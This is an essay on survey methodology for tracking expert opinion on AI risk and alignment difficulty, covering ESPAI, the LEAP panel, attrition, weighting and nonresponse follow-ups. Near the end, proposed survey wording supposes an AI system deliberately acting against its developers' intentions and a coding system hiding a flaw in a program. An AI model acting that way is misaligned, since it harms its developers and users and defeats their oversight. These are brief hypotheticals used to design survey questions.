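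The direction of this bias in ESPAI is unclear. Worried researchers may be more eager than average to respond, but some committed sceptics refuse on principle, and the $50 payment attracts people who don't feel strongly either way. Each of these effects could vary between rounds.

### The spread of ESPAI answers

Researchers disagreed widely in 2023 about when HLMI would arrive. Among those who gave the number of years until a 50% chance of HLMI, the middle 70% answered between 7 and 50 years. Among those who gave a probability of HLMI within 20 years, the middle 70% ranged from 4% to 75%. Respondents did not generally seem to feel that far apart. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 people how far their own view of HLMI's timing was from that of a typical colleague in the field, only 10% thought they disagreed a lot, and 44% thought they did not disagree much. Either many people misjudge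 what their colleagues think, or they regard a gap of a few decades as moderate.

Adamczewski's figures cover only the 2023 round, so they can't show whether disagreement about dates grew or shrank. For earlier rounds, Grace's team published charts of randomly selected individual curves, which give an impression of the range but don't quantify it.

The published results on risk contain no standard deviations or interquartile ranges. Grace and colleagues' charts of the mean answers show standard errors, which are the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of answers. The question on the long-run effect of HLMI had 559 answers in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023. If the standard deviation were 13 points in both years, the error bar would be 0.55 points in 2022 and 0.25 in 2023. The bar would be shorter only because more people answered, so, as with the confidence band around the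 HLMI curve, it would be a mistake to read it as a sign of agreement.

The other published figures on that question suggest that the upper half of the answers moved closer to the middle. Between 2022 and 2023, the median probability given for an extremely bad outcome did not change, but the mean and the share of respondents who answered 10% or more both fell. At the low end, a quarter of respondents answered 0% in 2022, but Grace and colleagues don't report the equivalent share for 2023. The direct question about extinction or similar disempowerment shows no such narrowing, since its median stayed the same and its mean rose slightly.

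Average probabilities for the five outcomes are hard to interpret as a measure of disagreement. The mean probability for the two extreme outcomes combined fell from 38% in 2022 to 32% in 2023. Fewer respondents may have held extreme views, or individual respondents may have been more cautious and put more probability on the middle outcomes. In 2023, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, so much of the spread is within individual answers.

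Portfolio reports that 26% of respondents in the 2024 round put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 25% or more, so the upper quartile was at least 25%. There is no comparable published figure for 2023.

AI Impacts has published more about the questions on alignment and safety research. Respondents choose from five options, and AI Impacts gives the percentage for each, which is enough to calculate a spread. The table scores the options from 1 (the least important, valuable, difficult, urgent or likely) to 5. The 2022 percentages and most of the 2016 ones come from AI Impacts' page on the 2022 round, the 2023 percentages from its page on the 2023 round, and the 2016 answers on importance from Slate Star Codex. The standard deviation would be 0 if everyone chose the same option, 1.41 if the five options were equally popular, and 2 if half the respondents chose each end.

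| Question | Round | Average score | Standard deviation | Share choosing either end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How hard Russell's problem is, compared with others in AI | 2022 | 3.64 | 1.11 | 31% |
| | 2023 | 3.62 | 1.02 | 24% |
| How important it is | 2016 | 3.03 | 1.08 | 16% |
| | 2022 | 3.57 | 1.09 | 25% |
| | 2023 | 3.48 | 0.99 | 18% |
| How valuable it is to work on today | 2022 | 2.85 | 1.09 | 18% |
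| | 2023 | 3.02 | 1.06 | 17% |
| How much society should prioritize AI safety research | 2016 | 3.45 | 0.99 | 19% |
| | 2022 | 3.89 | 1.03 | 35% |
| | 2023 | 3.94 | 0.99 | 36% |
| How likely the argument for an intelligence explosion is to be correct | 2016 | 2.67 | 1.33 | 37% |
| | 2022 | 2.74 | 1.24 | 27% |
| | 2023 | 2.68 | 1.27 | 32% |

The last question is about an argument that AI systems doing nearly all research could speed up technological progress more than tenfold within five years. In all three rounds, researchers disagreed more on this question than on any question about alignment in the table.

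The answers on difficulty come closest to measuring disagreement about alignment. Their average barely moved between 2022 and 2023, but the standard deviation fell from 1.11 to 1.02. Fewer people chose "much easier" and fewer chose "much harder". The answers on importance narrowed by about the same amount. AI Impacts' page for 2022 doesn't give the number of respondents for these questions. If there were about 260, as for the question on the priority of safety research, each fall is about twice its standard error, which is only suggestive. The same people answered both questions, so the second result adds less evidence than it would from a separate sample.

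Even if the range of answers did narrow, respondents may not agree more about how hard alignment is. The 2023 round drew on a wider range of venues, which could itself have changed the spread of answers. Grace checked that the original and added venues gave similar typical answers, but this check did not cover the spread. Respondents could also have given more similar answers because the release of ChatGPT led them to think of chatbots when they read Russell's argument, without agreeing any more about the systems he described.

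Between 2016 and 2022, the average importance rating rose by half a point but the standard deviation hardly changed, so researchers disagreed about as much as before.

The five-point scales also limit what the table can show. In 2023, 34% of respondents said society should prioritize safety research "much more", the highest option. Some of them may have wanted far more than others, but they all count as agreeing. As more respondents choose the top option, the standard deviation tends to fall even if their views differ as much as before. The scoring also treats the step from "as hard" to "harder" as equal to the step from "harder" to "much harder", and respondents may not see it that way.

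Other alignment questions were asked only in 2023. Respondents rated how likely some AI systems were to have each of eleven traits in 2043, and no more than 55% chose "very likely" or "very unlikely" for any trait. Repeating the questions in a later round could show whether opinion had become firmer.

### What the open data allow

AI Impacts has released anonymised answers from the 2022 and 2023 rounds, so anyone can calculate the missing figures on risk for those years. It also released software with Adamczewski's report and, in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, invites readers to use it for their own analyses. The earlier analysis depended on notebooks that someone had to run in a particular, undocumented order. Adamczewski's version is reproducible, and AI Impacts plans to use it for future rounds.

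The software handles only the timing questions, which are harder to analyze because each forecast needs a curve fitted through three points. For the extinction questions, each respondent gave one number, so a spreadsheet is enough to calculate the standard deviation, the middle half, the share of zeros and the share of answers above any threshold. Doing this for the 2023 answers would show whether the upper quartile was already at 25% before the 2024 round.

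Comparisons with 2022 would be less certain. Only 149 people answered the general wording of the extinction question that year, so a 95% confidence interval for the upper quartile would run from about the 68th to the 82nd percentile of their answers. When people favour round numbers, that range could easily include both 10% and 30%. The question on the long-run effect of HLMI had 559 answers in 2022, so it is a better basis for comparing the two rounds.

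An analyst could also use the 2023 file to measure how much of the disagreement lies between people who have thought a great deal about the social impacts of advanced AI and people who have thought very little about them. If most of the variance lay within those groups, a moderate change in their shares of respondents could not move the overall spread far unless one group was much more divided than the other. Applying the same test to the rise in the median between 2023 and 2024 would also require the individual answers from the 2024 round.

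## Panels that question the same experts again

ESPAI surveys a new set of people in each round, so even someone with every individual answer couldn't tell who had changed their mind. A panel records those changes directly because it questions the same people again.

Suppose 47 of 100 researchers give a catastrophe at least a 10% chance in one year and 51 do the next, which is about the shift in ESPAI between 2023 and 2024. Two separate samples would provide only those totals. If the same 100 people answered both times, the organisers could see whether four had crossed the 10% threshold and none had dropped below it, or whether 24 had moved up and 20 had moved down. The first pattern would suggest a small, real shift among people with firm views. The second would mean that 44 people had crossed the threshold in one direction or the other within a year, so the net change of four would mean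 very little.

A panel can also show whether two opposing sides are moving closer together, provided analysts group people by something other than their first answer, such as their field. If they group people by first answer, the high group will nearly always come down and the low group go up, because error made some of the first answers extreme. If real opinions have a standard deviation of 15 points and errors one of 8, people who first answered 20 points above the mean will average only about 15.6 points above it the second time. More than a fifth of the gap closes although nobody has reconsidered anything.

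### Stayers, joiners and leavers

Real panels lose members and recruit new ones, so a change in their average still has several sources. An analyst can separate them exactly:

change in the mean = (a₂ − a₁) + j × (b − a₂) − l × (c − a₁)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the first-wave and second-wave averages for the people who answered both. Joiners make up a share j of the second wave and average b. Leavers made up a share l of the first wave and averaged c.

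Suppose 100 experts give risk estimates in the first wave. The 20 who then leave averaged 6% and the 80 who stay averaged 12%, so the first mean is 10.8%. In the second wave, the stayers average 10% and 40 newcomers average 22%, so the mean is 14%. The published mean rises by 3.2 points, even though the experts who answered both waves became less worried on average. The stayers' change of opinion contributed −2 points, the newcomers +4 and the departures +1.2.

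Unlike Kitagawa's method, this one needs no groups, so a stayer's change of mind can't pass for a change in composition.

### What panels get wrong

Panels lose members, and leaving can be related to opinion. In the milder case, people with a particular view leave more often. An analyst can detect this by comparing the first-wave answers of those who left and those who stayed, and changes in the stayers' answers may still be a fair guide to how opinion has changed.

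Dropout is a worse problem when people leave because their opinion has changed. Suppose all 100 members of a panel start with an estimate of 10%, and 20 of them later raise it to 30%. Half of those 20 then stop answering, perhaps because they have left research to campaign, and so do eight of the 80 who didn't change. The average estimate of the original 100 has risen by 4 points, but the average among the 82 who remain has risen by only 2.4. The first-wave answers would not reveal this bias, because they were all the same.

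A high response rate within a panel can hide how few people joined it. Pew Research Center's *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (2026) reports that 3,554 of 4,173 sampled panel members, or 85%, answered a July 2026 survey. After Pew accounted for people who had refused to join or had since left, the cumulative rate was 3%. Pew has a sound basis for adjusting its results because it recruits from a random sample of American adults. An expert panel with similar response rates would have a much weaker basis for doing so.

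Panels also lose members over time. Ipsos' *KnowledgePanel 2025 Year in Review* (2026) reports that attrition from the company's large American panel averaged 3% a month, the lowest rate since 2020. At that rate, a panel that recruited no new members would keep about 69% of its members after one year and 33% after three.

Another problem is panel conditioning, in which answering a panel's questions changes its members. Someone who makes forecasts about AI every month may start to follow the news more closely, remember earlier answers and try to match them, or learn which replies lead to tedious follow-up questions. If thinking about AI risk makes people more worried, the panel's level of worry would rise over time simply because its members keep being asked about it.

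Finally, a panel becomes less representative as new researchers enter the field. If the number of researchers grew as fast as the number of papers at the main AI conferences, about 26% a year, the people eligible for a panel at the start would make up at most half of the field three years later, even if none had left. The panel would still show how the original group's views had changed, but not what the field as a whole thought.

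### Refreshment and rotation

Organisers can add a refreshment sample, a newly drawn group of people who answer the same questions at the same time as the existing members. Suppose a panel's average estimate in its third year is 14%, while a fresh sample from the organisers' original list averages 11% and one from an up-to-date list averages 9%. The 3-point gap between the panel and the first fresh sample comes from attrition and conditioning, and the 2-point gap between the two fresh samples comes from changes in who belongs to the field.

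This works only if interest in the subject had about the same effect each time on who accepted the invitation, and nobody can check that from the answers alone.

A rotating panel replaces some of its respondents on a schedule. The Current Population Survey, which the US government uses to measure unemployment, interviews a household for four months, leaves it alone for eight and interviews it for another four. Three-quarters of the households in any month were also in the survey the month before. Every month also includes some households on their first interview. These have tended to report more unemployment than returning households, an effect that researchers could find only because both groups answer in the same month.

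Rotation shortens the record of each person's answers. A panel that replaced a quarter of its experts each year would have nobody with more than four years of answers. Experts may take longer than that to change their minds about AI risk, or may do so within a month of a new model's release. A panel can keep some experts permanently and rotate the rest, but the number willing to take part limits how many groups it can be divided into.

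### Professional forecasters of the American economy

Economists faced the problem of changing expert panels long before anyone surveyed AI researchers. The Survey of Professional Forecasters began in 1968, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia has run it since 1990. Every quarter a few dozen forecasters, mostly from banks, consultancies and universities, predict American inflation, output and unemployment. They are anonymous, but each has an identification number, so analysts can follow one person's forecasts over time.

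Newspapers and economists usually follow the average or median forecast from quarter to quarter. In 2011, Joseph Engelberg, Charles Manski and Jared Williams objected that this confuses changes in forecasters' expectations with changes in who is forecasting, because people join, leave and skip quarters. They proposed comparing two quarters using only the forecasters who answered in both, and examining how each one's prediction changed.

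A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter in a small group. Three forecasters predict inflation of 2%, 2% and 5%, for an average of 3%. The third then leaves, a newcomer predicts 1.5%, and the other two raise their forecasts to 2.5%. The average falls to about 2.2%, so a central bank that looked only at the averages would conclude that expectations were falling, even though both forecasters who answered twice had raised theirs.

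The fixed group also has a weakness, because it leaves out anyone who missed either quarter. If forecasters tend to skip the survey when they are least sure, the comparison includes only those whose views were steadiest. Analysts can at least check economic forecasts against the official figures within a year or two.

### Who belongs to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to survey the same AI experts roughly every month for at least three years. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) call it the first continuous panel survey of AI experts. The closest precedents, such as the 2019 study that went back to ESPAI's first respondents, compared the answers of people who had taken two surveys.

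They wanted the people policymakers would be most likely to consult, whereas ESPAI targets conference authors. The table shows whom they looked for, and its last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Group | How the organisers found them | People on the full list | Completed at least one survey | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | Most-cited AI authors, authors of top-rated papers at NeurIPS and ICLR, professors at leading departments | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
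| Economists | Most-cited authors on technology and growth, a standing panel of prominent economists, people at events on the economics of AI | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | Contributors to leading models, technical staff at heavily funded AI companies | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | Research staff at think tanks that work on AI | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |
| Total | | 4,013 | 280 | 7.0% |

Invited people could also recommend others. They were asked on the form to name two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with, which helps avoid recruiting circles of friends. These recommendations led to 172 more invitations. In all, 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys. That total is larger than the table's, probably because it includes people who were recommended.

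LEAP also has 60 superforecasters, people with records of unusually accurate predictions. Most came from a tournament on predicting world events that an American intelligence research agency ran. About 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of 12 surveys, or about $167 per survey, compared with ESPAI's single payment of $50. They can also win prizes for accurate forecasts and well-argued explanations. Each survey has five or six questions, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on it. Of the listed experts, 7% took part, compared with the 10% who replied to ESPAI in 2024, though a year of monthly surveys is a much larger commitment.

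Murphy and colleagues have better evidence than anyone has published for ESPAI that people's outlook affects whether they respond. They checked whether each person on the list had ties to Effective Altruism, a movement that has paid much attention to AI risk, and counted anyone who worked on AI safety as having such ties. People with these ties made up 14% of those invited and 28% of respondents, so they were about 2.4 times as likely to take part as people without them. This is more than the 1.5-fold effect of opinion that Christiano guessed for ESPAI, but it may be unusually strong because the institute and its funder, Open Philanthropy, are well known within the movement.

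Staff of the leading AI companies, by contrast, were less likely to respond, making up 18% of the people invited and 8% of respondents. Twenty of the panel's industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

The organisers correct for these differences by weighting answers so that respondents match the list on age, experience, gender, continent, education, company and ties to Effective Altruism. In the first three waves, which were mostly about the capabilities, adoption and effects of AI, weighting usually left the median forecast unchanged and never moved a median by more than 0.38 of a standard deviation. The weights could matter far more on questions about catastrophe. If people with ties to Effective Altruism put the chance of a catastrophe at 30% on average and others put it at 8%, doubling the first group's share of respondents from 14% to 28% would raise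 an unweighted mean by about 3 points, more than ESPAI's whole rise between 2023 and 2024.

LEAP's weights also give each of the four groups a quarter of the total, so economists and policy staff together account for half the weight in any headline figure. Its "median expert" is therefore the weighted median across all four groups, not the median AI researcher.

### How many members stayed

Murphy and colleagues report that the number of experts completing a survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves and by 4% between the second and third. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports 277 experts in the second wave. Only 339 experts completed any of the three waves, so the net drop from the first wave to the second was at most 62 experts, or 18%. The 23% figure may use the second wave as its base. Either way, the larger drop came between the first two waves.

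Between the second and third waves, the policy group lost about seven people and the economist group lost about one. Such differences are too small to matter in a single month, but they would gradually change the mix of respondents if they persisted.

The eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered both that survey and the first. At most 399 can have answered the first, so about two-thirds or more returned nine months later. That is a higher share than the 24% of ESPAI's 2016 respondents who replied when Zhang's team wrote to them three years later. But if experts returned at the same rate as the whole group, the experts who answered both surveys would be only about one in twenty of the people on the original list.

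The organisers expect attrition to limit what they can learn. They plan to monitor it to keep the sample large enough and to see whether it biases the results. Some people may join late, but Murphy and colleagues don't set out a programme for refreshing or rotating the panel. The panel would need one to describe the field as well in 2028 as it did in 2025.

Conditioning will be difficult to avoid because the design gives members background information and past data with each question, and lets them compare their forecasts with everyone else's once the organisers publish the results. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that shared background makes the forecasts less independent. Conditioning probably makes members better informed, and it also makes them less like the experts who never joined.

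### The first repeated question

LEAP asks some questions once and intends to repeat others every year. The first repeat, in the eighth wave, was a question about how large AI's impact will be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank inventions. Credit cards are at level 7 (a technology of the decade), electricity is at level 8 (a technology of the century), agriculture is at level 9, and the rise of human beings is at level 10. Members divide 100% among the levels.

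The Forecasting Research Institute compared panel members' forecasts with their own earlier ones. Experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. Among members, 74% stayed within one level of their first forecast, 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one, so much of the individual movement cancelled out.

These changes look small but are probably not due to chance. If three-quarters of people moved by less than one level, the standard deviation of the individual changes was about 0.9 levels. If about 50 of the 264 were superforecasters, each group's average rise was roughly three times its standard error. It is also reassuring that the full expert samples moved the same way, from an average 32% chance of level 9 or above in 2025 to 35% in 2026.

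The gap between the two groups fell from 0.36 of a level to 0.17. Errors in the first answers can't explain this, because the analysts grouped people by type, not by their answers. But the narrowing is only about 1.4 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. If the narrowing is real, it happened because both groups came to expect more impact and the superforecasters, who started lower, moved more.

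The institute published this result under a headline about AI timelines, which could mislead readers. The same survey did produce a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), conditional on its arriving before 2100, but the repeated question was a different one, so the result doesn't show whether members' expected date for AGI changed. The impact scale also doesn't measure whether the impact would be good or bad, so two people could both choose level 9 while one expected abundance and the other a disaster.

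*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that repeated questioning may help distinguish real changes of opinion from noise. Two waves are barely enough to do this. If a person's answers contain errors with a standard deviation of 8 points, the difference between two answers will have a standard deviation of about 11 points even when their opinion is fixed. A third wave helps because someone who changed their mind should stay near the new answer, while someone who made an error should return to the old one.

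LEAP's published questions do not so far measure how hard its members think alignment is. Murphy and colleagues listed AI safety among the subjects for later waves. In the ninth wave, which the institute reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, members estimated the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population, both from any source and directly from AI. The other subjects included smaller harmful events, cybercrime, democratic backsliding and government limits on the release of AI models. Everyone can recognise a death toll, but a question about one, like ESPAI's general extinction question, doesn't separate failed alignment from other causes.

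### A share of votes reported as a probability

One of LEAP's best-known results was at first reported wrongly. The organisers described slow, moderate and rapid paths for AI up to 2030. In the rapid one, AI systems would write prize-worthy novels, compress years of research into days and outperform any human software engineer. Murphy and colleagues originally wrote that the average expert gave a 23% chance that the world would be closest to this path.

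The question had actually asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each path at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed the difference, and *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argues that even a perfect reasoner would answer the two questions differently.

Two experts can forecast the same share of panelists calling progress rapid while disagreeing about how likely rapid progress is. In an invented example, one expert sees a 25% chance of rapid progress. She expects 80% of the panel to call progress rapid if it is and 5% to do so if it isn't, so her forecast is 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 5, or about 24%. The other is certain that progress will be moderate but, knowing his colleagues, expects 24% of them to call it rapid, so he also enters 24%.

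The institute has reworded the result to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid path. Copies of the earlier version still circulate. The probability the experts themselves would have given is still unknown, and the 23% figure remains a poor measure of it.

The answer to the question itself will also depend on who belongs to the panel in 2030. The same problem affects the AGI question, which concerns the date when more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that AGI exists. Suppose 45 of 100 members agree and 55 don't. If 15 of the unconvinced then resign, 45 of the remaining 85 agree, which is 53%, and the question would be settled as if AGI had arrived, even though neither the technology nor anyone's opinion had changed. Asking a panel to settle a question does give forecasters something to predict when no official statistic exists, but the organisers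 would have to fix in advance whose votes count to keep the answer meaningful.

### Four months of argument

LEAP's members forecast alone and do not debate. In its predecessor, the institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, participants worked together and debated. According to a post Hadshar wrote with the institute, 169 people, split fairly evenly between superforecasters and experts, spent four months on questions about catastrophes and human extinction. The tournament had four stages and rewarded persuasive explanations as well as accurate forecasts.

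The two sides still disagreed widely about AI at the end of the tournament. In its 2023 report, by Ezra Karger and colleagues, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Few people had changed their minds, even among the most active participants. Murphy and colleagues also conclude that debate generally failed to resolve the disagreements, and they give this as a reason for designing LEAP without teams or deliberation.

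The failure to converge is better evidence than the medians, because the same people heard the arguments and had a financial reason to engage with them. It counts against the idea that experts disagree about AI risk mainly because they haven't heard the other side's arguments. Some participants may have found them unconvincing, and four months may be too short to change a view held for years.

In a later study, Josh Rosenberg and colleagues questioned 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other. The participants also looked for questions about events before 2030 whose answers would change their minds. The researchers calculated that learning the answer to one of the best of these questions would close the roughly 20-point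 gap by only about one point on average.

Waiting may not settle the matter quickly either. The institute has since checked the tournament's short-range predictions and found that both experts and superforecasters had substantially underestimated AI progress. Murphy and colleagues report that accuracy on those predictions did not correlate with people's long-term beliefs. A panel can identify the members who best predicted the last three years, but in this case they were neither more nor less likely to be worried than the others.

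## What a trustworthy long-run measure would need

Forecasting records cannot yet show who judges alignment best, so the organisers of a long-run survey have to decide in advance whose opinions they will track. They then have to keep changes in who answers from looking like changes of opinion or hiding real ones. Most of the methods they need are decades old, and some cost almost nothing.

### Whose judgement counts

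The organisers would start by writing a definition of each group of experts, called a stratum, and listing its members. Four strata would cover most of the people whom newspapers and governments cite on the difficulty of alignment.

| Stratum | Who belongs | Where the names come from | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference authors | Everyone who has published at a fixed set of venues, subdivided by year of first publication | Conference proceedings | Shared names and wrong email addresses |
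| Technical staff at frontier companies | Researchers and engineers employed at named companies on a fixed date | Staff lists, or the contributor lists of papers about the companies' models | Employers may refuse |
| Alignment specialists | People whose recent published work is mainly about alignment | Papers and the staff pages of research groups | Few people, many of whom know the organisers |
| Critics of risk claims | People who had published an argument against claims of catastrophic risk before a fixed date | Papers, books and essays | Unclear boundaries, and refusals on principle |

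The organisers would assign each person to one stratum when they enter the survey and keep them there, even if they change jobs or opinions, so that changes of opinion aren't mistaken for changes in the pool's composition. The organisers can record people's current employers separately.

Critics are the hardest group to define, because they object for different reasons. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) describes scholars who fault the AI safety field for its ties to Effective Altruism and its neglect of AI's effects on society. These scholars may think that talk of extinction distracts from present harms without thinking that alignment is easy. Other critics believe that advanced systems will be simple to control, or that nobody will build them soon. The organisers should recruit all of these critics and ask each for a reason, because only some of the reasons concern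 the difficulty of alignment.

Bo and colleagues' survey also shows how small the groups become when a small sample is divided. They surveyed 93 researchers who work on AI safety or ethics and sorted them by main field into technical (32), sociotechnical (26), governance (25) and normative (10). In a group of ten, one person changing an answer moves the percentage by ten points. They recruited mostly from a conference's database and added volunteers from social media, and 91% of the participants were in North America or Europe.

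People disagree about which group's views should count most on alignment difficulty. Alignment specialists have studied the problem longest, but researchers who think it easy or unimportant rarely make a career of it. Company staff work with the most capable systems, but their jobs and shares could influence their answers. Conference authors are the largest group, but only about one in ten of those who answered ESPAI in 2023 had thought a great deal about the social impacts of such systems. The groups may also disagree about what counts as evidence. Bo and colleagues found that technical researchers tended to value studies of human participants less than others did.

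The organisers can avoid choosing weights by reporting each stratum separately. Suppose that conference authors give a mean probability of catastrophe of 12%, company staff 20%, alignment specialists 35% and critics 3%. If authors make up 90% of the total headcount, company staff 5%, specialists 3% and critics 2%, weighting by headcount gives an overall mean of 12.9%. Weighting the strata equally gives 17.5%. Neither figure is wrong, but the gap between them is larger than any change that ESPAI has measured in its mean probability of extinction.

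No weighting of experts is neutral, as some critics of expert surveys argue, but this counts against a single headline figure more than against surveys. Newspapers will still want one number, and might pick the stratum with the most dramatic result if the organisers don't supply a combined figure. The organisers could publish one with weights fixed in advance, next to the four separate results, so that readers can apply other weights.

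Differences in who counts as an expert already make published results hard to compare. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), 33% of practitioners had a favourable view of AI's long-term impact, compared with 56% of the experts in the Pew Research Center's 2025 survey. But the general public was also less favourable in the newer study, at 10% compared with 17% in Pew's, so the definition of an expert can't explain the whole gap. If the experts' odds of holding a favourable view had fallen by the same factor as the public's, Pew's 56% would have become about 41%. The remaining eight points could then come from the difference between practitioners and Pew's experts.

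### What weighting can correct

Within a stratum, the organisers can weight respondents to match the full list on traits recorded for everyone, such as region and year of first publication. This matters when groups give very different answers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that in the first ESPAI round, Asian respondents expected HLMI in 30 years and North Americans in 74. A simple average of the two groups would fall by 4.4 years if the Asian share of respondents grew by ten percentage points.

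Weighting also reduces precision. Suppose a group makes up 20% of the list but only 5% of the replies. Each of its respondents must count four times and everyone else slightly less than once, so 1,000 weighted replies are about as precise as 680 unweighted ones. If the group's 50 respondents are unrepresentative of the group, weighting can make the result worse.

Above all, weights can only correct for traits that the organisers know for everyone on the list, including those who didn't reply. Joshua Blake, who reviewed the paper in a discussion of the 2023 round, asked for an attempt to correct for response bias by weighting. He thought the paper's own analysis suggested that this would change little except to widen the spread, because women were more uncertain and replied less often. Neither gender nor region is a proxy for concern about risk, though ties to Effective Altruism, which LEAP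 weights for, come closer.

### Returning to the people who did not reply

A panel with yearly refreshment would separate changed minds from turnover among the people who answer. It would not reveal the opinions of people who never answer, and for that the organisers could use a method that Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz, statisticians at the United States Census Bureau, published in 1946. They proposed posting a cheap questionnaire to everyone, then sending interviewers to a random sample of the people who had not replied. The extra expense falls only on that small sample. Because chance selects its members, their answers can represent all the nonrespondents:

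estimate = share who replied × their average + share who did not × average of the follow-up sample

Suppose AI Impacts invites 16,000 researchers and 1,600 reply, of whom 51% give a catastrophe at least a 10% chance. It then picks 400 of the 14,400 who didn't reply at random, tries much harder to reach them, and gets 200 answers, of which 35% give at least a 10% chance. The estimate for the whole list is 0.10 × 51 + 0.90 × 35, or 36.6%. Its standard error is about 3 points, compared with 1.25 for the original 51%, but the follow-up has removed an error of 14 points.

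A follow-up of this size would detect large biases but miss small ones. If worried researchers were 1.5 times as likely as others to reply, a share of 51% among respondents would imply about 40% among nonrespondents, and 200 follow-up answers would have an 85% chance of revealing the gap. If they were 1.2 times as likely, the share among nonrespondents would be 46%, and the organisers would need about 1,500 follow-up answers to detect the gap. A 1.2-fold change in selection is enough to produce the whole rise in this share between 2023 and 2024. An affordable follow-up could therefore test whether the published level is badly wrong, but could hardly settle a dispute about four or five percentage points.

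The follow-up will also have nonrespondents. In the example, half of the 400 still didn't answer, and they stand for 45% of the whole list. Before the follow-up, the true share could have been anywhere between 5% and 95%. If the people who answered it represent the half of the original nonrespondents who would answer a follow-up, the range shrinks to between 21% and 66%, which is still wide but rules out the most extreme claims on both sides.

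Higher payment may not win over reluctant people. In the discussion of Grace's 2023 results, the commenter lilly proposed inviting only about 4,000 randomly chosen researchers and offering each of them $100. Even if 30% accepted, the payments would total $120,000, less than the $138,000 lilly estimated for the actual survey. Christiano agreed that a smaller group with larger payments could be a good way to measure nonresponse bias, and thought it might be more respectful of researchers' time. Grace replied that her team had already tried $100 without success.

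Lilly's plan would replace the large, cheap survey, whereas Hansen and Hurwitz's method keeps it and adds a follow-up. The follow-up can also encourage replies in ways other than payment. AI Impacts sent its main invitations on 15 October 2023 and closed the survey on 24 October, which left out anyone who spent those nine days travelling or finishing a paper. The organisers could give the follow-up group two months, cut the questionnaire to three questions, and ask a colleague in the same subfield to telephone. They should also invite a few hundred new people at the same time. Otherwise, if alarming news broke between the two phases, they couldn't tell whether the follow-up group's answers differed because the group held different views from the first respondents or because it answered later.

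### Reaching company staff

Frontier companies have begun to give outside researchers access. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks in 2026 to study how much AI was speeding up the company's work. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from their report, and a co-founder said the data were proprietary and could have helped competitors. Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff "employee-like" access, but company policy still determines what outsiders may see.

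A survey of opinion needs far less access than METR had, because a researcher's estimate of how long alignment will take contains no trade secrets. Each company would give an independent statistician a list of its technical staff, with each person's team and year of joining. The statistician would draw the sample, write to people at their private addresses and keep the answers. The companies would see only the combined results from all of them. Each would also have to agree beforehand not to edit or delay publication, and to let the organisers announce any withdrawal.

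If an employer refuses, the organisers can build a partial list from the contributors named in papers about its models. LEAP's organisers did so for their industry group, although few people on the list took part. Field and colleagues persuaded staff from four large companies to give long interviews, but volunteers can't replace a sample. Palisade's interviews, which SMARTmania describes, over-represent safety teams, and weighting can't recover the views of teams from which nobody agreed to speak.

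A company that leaves the survey can create a false trend. Suppose two companies with equal numbers of staff have mean estimates of 25% and 10%, which average 17.5%. If the less worried company withdraws, the published figure rises to 25%. The organisers should calculate each year's change only from companies that took part in both years.

Colleagues also tend to think alike, which reduces the information in their answers. If respondents come in teams of five and the correlation between teammates' opinions is 0.2, then 300 answers give about as much information as 167 from unconnected people. Sampling one person from each of many teams is better than sampling everyone from a few.

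### Questions whose meaning stays fixed

ESPAI's one direct question on difficulty asks how hard Russell's problem is "compared to other problems in AI", a comparison that shifts whenever researchers solve some of those other problems. A better question would describe a particular system, a fixed amount of work and a definition of success. For example:

"Suppose a company has an AI system that can do any computer-based job as well as the best people and can work unsupervised for weeks. Before the company releases it, 1,000 researchers have five years to make it reliable. How likely is it that, in its first year of use by millions of people, the system will never deliberately act against its developers' intentions in a way that causes serious harm?"

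This wording separates difficulty from timing. Mara and Tomas, the invented experts who agreed about difficulty but expected HLMI at different dates, would give similar answers because the question fixes the time and the workforce. Asking about ten and twenty years as well would show how much each respondent thinks extra time would help, which is close to what people mean by difficulty.

The organisers could also ask respondents how much more research alignment will need than it took, starting from 2010, to predict the shapes of proteins or to build a program that could beat the best Go players. Researchers have since made the breakthroughs on both problems, so the next language model won't change how hard they were. Respondents could answer with a multiple, such as "ten times as much work", which ESPAI's five options don't allow.

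Survey researchers use a related technique when people apply the same scale differently. In 2004 Gary King and colleagues reported that people in China rated their own say in government higher than people in Mexico did, although Mexicans could vote their government out. Both groups had also rated the same fictional characters, and Chinese respondents rated these characters as having more say too. When King's team adjusted for that difference, the order of the two countries reversed. A survey on AI could ask everyone to rate the difficulty of two or three described tasks, such as checking that a coding system has not hidden a flaw in a program, before rating alignment. If ratings of every task fell together, respondents would probably be using the scale differently than before.

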